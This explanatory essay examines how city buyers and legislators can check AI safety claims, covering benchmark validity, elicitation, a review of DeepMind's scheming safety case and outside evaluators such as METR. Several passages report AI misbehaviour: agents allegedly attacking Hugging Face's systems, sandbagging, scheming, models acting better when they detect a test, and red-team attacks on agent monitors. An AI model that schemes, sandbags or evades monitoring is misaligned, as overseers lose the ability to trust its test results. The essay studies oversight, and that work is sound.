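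Several US states are trying to use a developer's statements in this way. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, many of them to parents, about products that were harmful.

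The complaints draw on OpenAI's public statements, including its app's age ratings of 12 and 13 and a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep. Parents could not have tested the age ratings when they appeared, but the states now compare them with reports that ChatGPT helped users plan violence or suicide. The states also cite OpenAI's later admissions about the July 2026 attack in which its experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

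OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It added that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that outside experts review its policies. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established the allegations, and they were still unproven when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis wrote about the suits on 4 December (2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

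A separate California suit, filed in November, supports the case for asking for records even more directly. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state compares those assurances with the Hugging Face attack and calls them misleading. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which can be true only if the company had such policies.

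OpenAI disputes this account. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had published a technical report on the attack, commissioned an independent report and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. No court has tested these allegations either.

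The suits show that state lawyers consider old statements worth collecting. It is not yet clear whether judges will accept them as proof of deception, and most were made to the public, not in reply to a list of questions. A supplier's signed answer to a city should be easier to use, because the city can show that it asked the question, received that answer and then bought the product.

Specific statements also give a plaintiff more to test, such as whether an alert reaches parents. Oregon, which sued the day after California, alleges that the teenage version of ChatGPT did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

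However, the benefit usually comes late. The employee has to choose a chatbot this month, and a lawsuit in three years won't help. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives a supplier's lawyers a reason to remove anything specific. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is not intended for production, in 89% of the limitations sections on the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 12% across all cards. They attribute this to how easily anyone can download and use the models. Whatever the reason, a buyer learns less from a general warning than from an example of the model failing.

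The fullest records often stay inside the company. Winecoff and Bogen point out that published documents may omit relevant details that internal ones contain. A state with subpoena power has much more leverage than a town clerk, but even a state can struggle to get internal documents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

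### When the document is missing or says little

New York City has tried making a document compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them every year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

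For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The search could not show that more than 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used any such tool, and others may have used one but decided that the law didn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score and then make up their own minds has no duty to post anything. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool counts, and outsiders can't see how they decided.

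Two hypothetical cases show how much this matters. In both, all 18 employers with a posted audit needed one. If the law covered tools at 100 of the 391 employers, 82 of the 373 without a posted audit were in breach, or 22%. If it covered tools at only 20, two were in breach, or about 0.5%. The students' search would have produced the same results in both cases. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

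The posted audits are also less informative than they look. They report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 34% of women, the ratio for women is 0.85. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also have posted nothing, after changing how it used the tool or concluding that the law had never applied. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain the high ratios.

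Supporters of asking for documents can answer part of this objection by requiring a reply even when there is no document to send. If every employer had to file a statement, even one saying "we use no such tool", filing nothing would break the rule and any false statement would be on record. The city employee can do this without a new law by asking the supplier to either send the test report or confirm in writing that there isn't one.

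That would not make the report more useful. A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would probably have an impact ratio close to 1 for every group, so it would do well in the audit. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the people the tool selects are good at the job.

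## The case for asking how the claim was tested

People who favour method questions think a claim is only as reliable as the test behind it. They worry most about records like New York's bias audits, which can be complete and accurate but unrelated to a hiring tool's main selling point.

The permit chatbot's supplier could do well on every question so far. It built the chatbot for permit offices, used suitable data, made a plan for errors and signed a dated test report. But suppose its own staff wrote the 600 test questions, in full English sentences, each about a single rule. The 90% score would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence that the chatbot is ready for residents who type half a sentence about a deck. A reviewer whose list doesn't ask how the claim was tested would miss this.

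People who favor asking how a claim was tested think the most common weakness is a broad claim based on a narrow test. Salaudeen and colleagues say such claims are common but do not count them.

### Matching the claim to the test

In Salaudeen and colleagues' method, the asker first identifies whether the claim is about something people can measure directly, such as how often a model gets sums right, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The asker then states exactly what the developer is claiming, for example that the model can replace a calculator, and checks whether the evidence supports it. High scores on school maths tests are good evidence for the calculator claim but poor evidence that the model is intelligent. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that even solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems doesn't show that a model matches a human expert's mathematical reasoning,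 which also takes common sense and adaptability.

Getting the supplier to state the claim specifically is often the most useful step for a buyer. The employee can't compare "accurate" with any test until the supplier explains what the chatbot is accurate at. If the supplier restates the claim as "answers 90% of residents' typed questions about this city's permits correctly", the employee can check the test report to see whether residents wrote the questions, whether the questions were about this city, and who decided which answers were correct.

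Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity to judge the match. In educational and psychological testing, validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score.

| Kind of validity | General question | Example for the permit chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Did it include appeals, and questions in Spanish? |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a measure that people already trust? | Do experienced clerks who check the answers reach a similar score? |
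| Construct | Does the test measure the ability it is supposed to measure? | Could the chatbot score well by matching keywords to page titles? |
| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | Does a score from two Ohio cities apply here? |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the score? | If the city cuts its phone line, which residents lose out? |

Once the supplier has described the test, someone who knows the permit office can at least partly answer most of the questions in the last column. Construct validity is usually the hardest to judge, because the person asking has to imagine how software might get the right answers for the wrong reason, as the face-reading programs that Bergstrom and West criticized seem to have done.

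### One science exam, three claims

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that someone might base on a high score.

The narrowest claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find that GPQA mostly supports this, since experts chose the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests. They would still like benchmark designers to publish guidance on interpreting the scores, so that nobody takes a high score as proof of general expertise in the three subjects.

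A broader claim, that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences, needs more evidence because GPQA leaves out subjects such as medicine and engineering. GPQA is also multiple-choice, and a scientist in a laboratory doesn't get a list of answers that includes the right one. Salaudeen and colleagues would therefore add more subjects and open-ended questions.

The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability at graduate level, and they find it largely unsupported. To defend it, a developer would have to test several kinds of reasoning, including tasks outside science such as logic puzzles or philosophical arguments, and compare the results with those of established reasoning tests. It would also help to show that models with high GPQA scores do well on real graduate exams.

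These ratings are four researchers' judgments, and another expert might rate the second claim higher. But the score is the same in all three cases, so a buyer who asks only for the score can't tell which claim it supports.

The best models now score close to the maximum on GPQA, which supports the narrowest claim about as strongly as this test can. But none of its 448 questions is about engineering, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how well a model reasons in that field. A model with a perfect score may well reason at graduate level in many fields, but the developer would have to show this with other tests. Until then, the broader claim is poorly supported, even if it is true.

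### When a low score is good news

Salaudeen and colleagues wrote mainly about claims that a model can do something, which must be supported by high scores. A developer that claims its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon needs a low score, which is easy to get with a poor test. The tester can give clumsy instructions, withhold tools that a real attacker would have, or stop after one try. A supplier whose chatbot does badly in such a test has a strong reason to find out why, but a developer may not investigate a low score that supports its safety claim.

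"We tested and found no dangerous ability" describes the result of a particular search. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper about the most capable models, makes this limit explicit when it lists claims that a model lacks a worrying ability "under a stated evaluation regime". Without knowing how the developer searched, a legislator can't tell whether the ability was absent or the testers missed it.

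The first question to ask is how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can greatly change a result. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests that Meta ran on one of its models. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He thinks Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests had not supported that conclusion.

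He also describes a test of AI research skills on which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15. DeepMind later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because companies publish too little for a systematic check. The examples show how large the effect can be, but not how often it occurs.

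Some of this effect is arithmetic. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a tester who gives it a single attempt will usually see it fail. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Someone who wants to make a weapon can keep trying for months, though they may be worse than the tester at recognizing which attempt worked.

AI testing seems to err more often by doing too little than too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case.

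The asker also needs to know what result would have counted as dangerous. Stein-Perlman found that companies rarely explained this. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, the point at which it can no longer measure improvement. On the other three, the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. There could be a good reason for this, since answering written questions is easier than working in a laboratory. But in its report, OpenAI didn't give a reason or say what score would have changed its conclusion.

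If a developer chooses its danger level after seeing the score, it can always set the level just above that score. The employee could make the same mistake with the permit chatbot by deciding that 82% is good enough after the supplier reports 82%.

Finally, the asker should check that the developer tested the version it released. Developers save many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, while training and adjusting it, and outside testers often see one of these before the launch. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", which suggests that the testers had to rely on what they were told.

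A model may also fail a test only because its safeguards make it refuse to answer. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user would get, while testing with them off shows what someone who gets past them might get. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio states that it had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that OpenAI's filter for biological content was off throughout. But according to *Audit Cards* (2025), most reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

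### A standard for reporting the test

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned these questions into a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. For example, a report gets only partial credit for stating whether a test is strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would indicate danger or safety, justify them, and state whether the developer chose them before running the test.

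In one of their sample entries, an imaginary developer registers its danger level in advance with an outside body. The level is 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, which is what science and engineering undergraduates score. If the model scores lower, the developer will treat the result as strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. If it scores higher, the developer will treat the result as only minor evidence of danger and test further. The results carry different weight because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A model that fails the test probably can't do that work, but a model that passes may not be able to either.

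McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out details that could help an attacker, provided the developers show them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which confirms in the report what it saw.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of the standard's creators, then used it to grade reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly, while none met the other seven. No report gave an example test question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

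The gaps could change how a reader understands the results. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models, which showed steady improvement but not whether the model had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of those comparisons favored the model because the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

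OpenAI's report shows that a test can hide differences between models when scores are near its ceiling. On a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which looked like no progress. The test's designers later ran the version they recommend, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to reveal the difference.

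The grading has limits. The graders applied their own standard to reports that companies had written before that standard existed, although two people graded most of the tests separately and the companies had a chance to object. The three reports are also more than a year old, and the graders had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. They had chosen companies already among the most open, so other developers' reports from that period were probably worse.

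A model with a good STREAM grade could still be unsafe. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer could meet the standard while describing a badly flawed test, because the standard covers only whether outsiders have enough information to find the flaws. The documents that buyers ask for have the same limit, but STREAM requires information about the test itself.

Companies' claims have also changed since those reports. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The companies argued that their safeguards made the models safe anyway, because filters would block harmful answers and security measures would stop criminals from stealing the models.

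A legislator who hears this claim should ask about the attacks instead of the exam: who tried to get past the filters, for how long, and whether the filters are always on. xAI said in 2025 that it had "deployed filters" but did not explain what they were or how well they worked. The answer may also contain an exception. Anthropic said it was well protected against organised criminals, but Stein-Perlman points out that its security standard excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model. He thinks this matters because an outsider could hack such an employee.

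### What six experts could not tell from the text

Some developers go beyond reporting scores and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

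The argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, as DeepMind's tests indicated. If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and DeepMind does not have to prove the much harder claim that the model's aims are good.

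*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of that safety case by six outsiders. The reviewers knew about system safety, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

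The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case lacked some basic facts. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to release the model or had written it purely as research. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so they adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, hundreds of deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that would surround it in use, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

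Barrett and colleagues want developers to give reviewers this information and to explain how the system could cause harm, how long the argument will remain valid and which parts of it the developers consider weakest. If some evidence must stay confidential, they want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of mistaken orders that cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change that nobody had to hide. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm. But the CrowdStrike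 case suggests that a model with the right access might need to get only one harmful change past the checks.

The reviewers judged the tests themselves much as they had judged GPQA. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but weakly supported the broader claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

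In a demanding review, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe. They held DeepMind's argument to the standards for a deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had ever used it to make one. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and attributed the argument's shortcomings to the state of the field.

Their difficulties had different causes. Nobody can yet settle from a written report whether a model held back during its tests, so a legislator who asks about sandbagging should expect an uncertain answer and distrust a confident one. But the six reviewers also couldn't tell from the text whether DeepMind used the safety case to approve a release or who would be using the model. DeepMind could have explained both in a sentence or two, and a legislator with no technical training could have asked about them. Barrett and colleagues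 say that with closer contact they might have rejected the argument quickly and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

### Putting method into plain language

Critics of method questions point out that asking them is easier than understanding the answers. The employee can learn to ask "How did you elicit the model's full capabilities?" but would not understand a reply about sampling settings and agent scaffolding. If six specialists needed three months for one safety case, it seems unreasonable to expect a town clerk to assess much in an afternoon.

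Advocates reply that some facts about a test need little translation. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects published test results and shows them in two ways. Researchers see the technical settings, including which ones are missing. Other readers see a summary such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", along with who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. Short notes explain what each test measures, its main caveat and who it is for. These notes help a reader carry out the three-step method, which two of the website's creators, Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on. For example, an employee who reads that a test measures graduate-level science can see without help that it has no bearing on building permits.

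The website covers 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the entries they checked lacked at least one setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. An employee can act on that last finding by asking whether anyone else has run the test and what score they got.

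But a warning that appears on 96.5% of entries does little to separate weak claims from sound ones. If half of the entries supported weak claims and all of those carried the warning, 93% of the entries supporting sound claims would carry it too. The warning's frequency shows that reporting is generally poor, which is useful to a legislator considering a new rule but hardly helps a buyer choose between two suppliers. Some developers may also have published their settings in places the website doesn't cover.

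It is not yet clear how well the summaries work. Reuel and colleagues interviewed about a dozen specialists and policy staff, who were generally positive. One said the website saved a huge amount of time. The team plans a systematic study of how people use the website. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate project with a similar name, proposes comparing short and detailed reports to see whether readers can recognize unsupported claims. Such a study would matter a great deal for non-specialists, who can misread even a clear account of a test.

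Plain language also works better for some facts than for others. Anyone can understand that a developer tested an earlier version of its model, or that it never decided what score would have stopped the release. The effort put into testing is harder to judge. A legislator can ask how long people spent trying to get past a model's safeguards, and will notice if the developer doesn't know. But if the answer is 240 hours, as in a sample entry McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard, the legislator still needs someone to explain whether that is a lot.

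## The case for relying on independent checks

People who favour independent checks argue that no set of questions can establish safety when the company making the claim supplies all the answers. The company decides what to test, which results to report and how to explain them, and it loses business if the results look bad. Advocates would have non-specialists ask only who else has checked the claim, what access the checkers had, and who controlled what they published, because they don't think a legislator should have to judge whether 240 hours is a lot.

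A city employee can understand the answers to questions about how a review was done. Suppose the supplier of a city's permit chatbot says an independent firm reviewed it. If the firm saw only a slide presentation and the supplier approved the final text, the review adds little to the supplier's word. The city would have better evidence if another city's clerks had tried the chatbot on their residents' questions and posted the results without asking the supplier, even if none of the clerks could program.

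Written reports leave out a lot. Six specialists spent three months on DeepMind's safety case without learning who would be using the model. Advocates of independent checks conclude that somebody must be able to question the developer's staff in person.

### How a novice can choose an expert

A non-specialist who relies on an independent check has to judge the evaluator instead of the claim. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice lacks the knowledge to check many of the experts' statements. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that may still help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He wrote about experts in general, so applying his list to AI evaluators extends his argument.

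A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman admits that this evidence is risky, since a quick, smooth reply may show only a talent for debate. Novices judging AI evaluators often have no debate to watch. One exception is a review by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests the most capable models. In its initial review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and framing. A legislator can understand that objection and look for Anthropic's reply, but can't easily tell how much the problems matter.

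Counting the experts who agree with a claim can mislead if they did not check it separately. Suppose an evaluator endorses 90% of sound safety claims and 30% of weak ones, and half of all claims are sound. One endorsement raises the chance that a claim is sound from 50% to 75%. A second evaluator with the same rates who tests the system separately raises it to 90%. But if the second evaluator only reads the first one's report and always agrees, the chance stays at 75%. Goldman argues that an extra believer adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Endorsements from three firms that all worked from the developer's own summary may therefore be little stronger evidence than an endorsement from one.

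AI evaluation has no established credentials for non-specialists to rely on. Evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that no standards govern how they work with companies or what their reports must include. Several have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions under which they disclose their evaluation methods and any conflicts of interest.

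Interests are probably the most useful of the five for a layperson, because asking who pays whom takes no technical training. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work. But it gets free use of their models, which it has acknowledged encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms.

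These facts are reasons for caution, but they don't show that any finding is wrong. METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that friendly relations haven't kept it quiet.

Goldman has more hope for track records, because a claim that a novice can't check today may become easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. A verdict that a model poses little risk of catastrophe is harder to check this way, because if disasters are rare, an evaluator who approves every model without examining it will have nearly the same record as a careful one.

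Asking what faults an evaluator has found is more informative. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026. It also lists two exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which a company can confirm by trying the attack itself.

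### What Anthropic agreed with METR

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explains that it can't make all its safety evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that evidence and share reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

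NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team can't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

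Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and evaluators at its level need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. A reader who learns only that "Anthropic works with independent evaluators" can't tell which of these arrangements applied to a particular report.

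The difference affected METR's own work within weeks. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had carried out the study under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

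Even so, the study told the public something it could not have learned from Anthropic's published documents. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. A reporter who had asked Anthropic for a document would have received the public report, from which a reader might as easily have guessed 1.3 as 1.97.

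In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

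Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, arguing that a detailed account could show competitors how to speed up, which would add to the risks METR worries about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says is open to several interpretations.

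An evaluator can reduce this problem by judging the redactions as well as the risk. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it, then assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether its reasons were good. Readers still can't see the missing text, but they learn whether someone who has seen it thinks the omission is justified.

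Evaluators also use question lists. In its review of an earlier sabotage report, METR said it had asked Anthropic to complete a checklist to confirm assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time.

### Auditors by pledge and by law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls and monitoring work as intended.

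Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. So one company could hire a team to attack its safeguards for three months, another could hire a firm to confirm that it follows its own procedures, and both could say they had kept the pledge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it could gain from stricter requirements.

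At the state level, Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California has a registry of AI auditors. A registry could help with Goldman's credentials by letting buyers look up an auditor. But a buyer who knows that an auditor is registered, or that a law required the audit, still doesn't know how much of the system the auditor saw or whether the developer edited the report.

### What a certificate covers

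A supplier with no outside evaluation of its chatbot may offer a certificate instead. Buyers often see SOC 2, which is strictly an accounting firm's report on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Another common certificate is for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To get it, a company must show an outside body that it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews how well these measures work.

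A clean SOC 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate attest to management processes, not to how a model behaves. The permit chatbot's supplier could have both even if its chatbot got one in five deck questions wrong. The ISO auditor would check whether the supplier has a process for handling wrong answers, but wouldn't have to count them.

A SOC 2 report is still relevant if the city employee wants to know who can open files with residents' home addresses. The employee should check which product and dates the report covers, because a company can get a report on one service and advertise it beside another.

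### What evaluators can't promise

Even a well-intentioned evaluator may get too little time. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, although the AEF-1 standard says at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

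Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and set their scope. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, while SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and giving up the veto answers part of the criticism. But a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably also decline to renew it.

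Outside testers would still face some problems even with more time and better access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test settings. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Method questions are meant to reveal these weaknesses in a developer's tests, but hiring an outsider doesn't remove them.

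The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies seldom make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator assessing that risk therefore has to rely largely on judgment, whereas an accountant can apply accepted rules to a company's books. If evaluators are relying on judgment, it matters more that the public can see their evidence, and heavy redaction does more harm.

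Outside evaluations still have value. Mallen also told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. The methods are much simpler for narrower claims, such as whether a chatbot answers permit questions correctly.

### The buyer's own trial

Outsiders can test many released products without the developer's help. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported covert tests of chatbot safeguards. A buyer such as a city can also run a trial. It would then know who did the checking and could decide what to publish, unless the contract forbids it.

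Suppose the city takes 200 questions at random from last year's emails, keeps them from the supplier and has two experienced clerks mark the chatbot's answers. To prevent the clerks from favouring either side, it mixes in answers that staff wrote and hides which are which. The clerks mark 164 of the chatbot's answers correct, or 82%. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 5 percentage points either way, so the supplier's claim of 90% probably doesn't hold for this city's questions. The employee has learned this without understanding how the chatbot works or trusting the supplier. The staff's score matters too, because a chatbot that scores 82% may still be an improvement if staff score only 75%.

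The same trial is much weaker evidence about small groups. If 12 of the 200 questions were in Spanish and the chatbot got nine right, its true success rate in Spanish could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The city would need to collect more Spanish questions, including some from residents who usually phone.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. If the chatbot discloses no home addresses in 200 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or about 150 disclosures a year at 10,000 questions a year. (If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.) To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the city would need about 30,000 answers with no disclosures.

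Even that trial would cover only residents asking ordinary questions. Someone trying to extract addresses would word the questions differently and keep trying, so the city would need testers who do the same. The result also applies only to the version the city tested. If the supplier changes the underlying model in the spring, the city has to repeat at least part of the trial.

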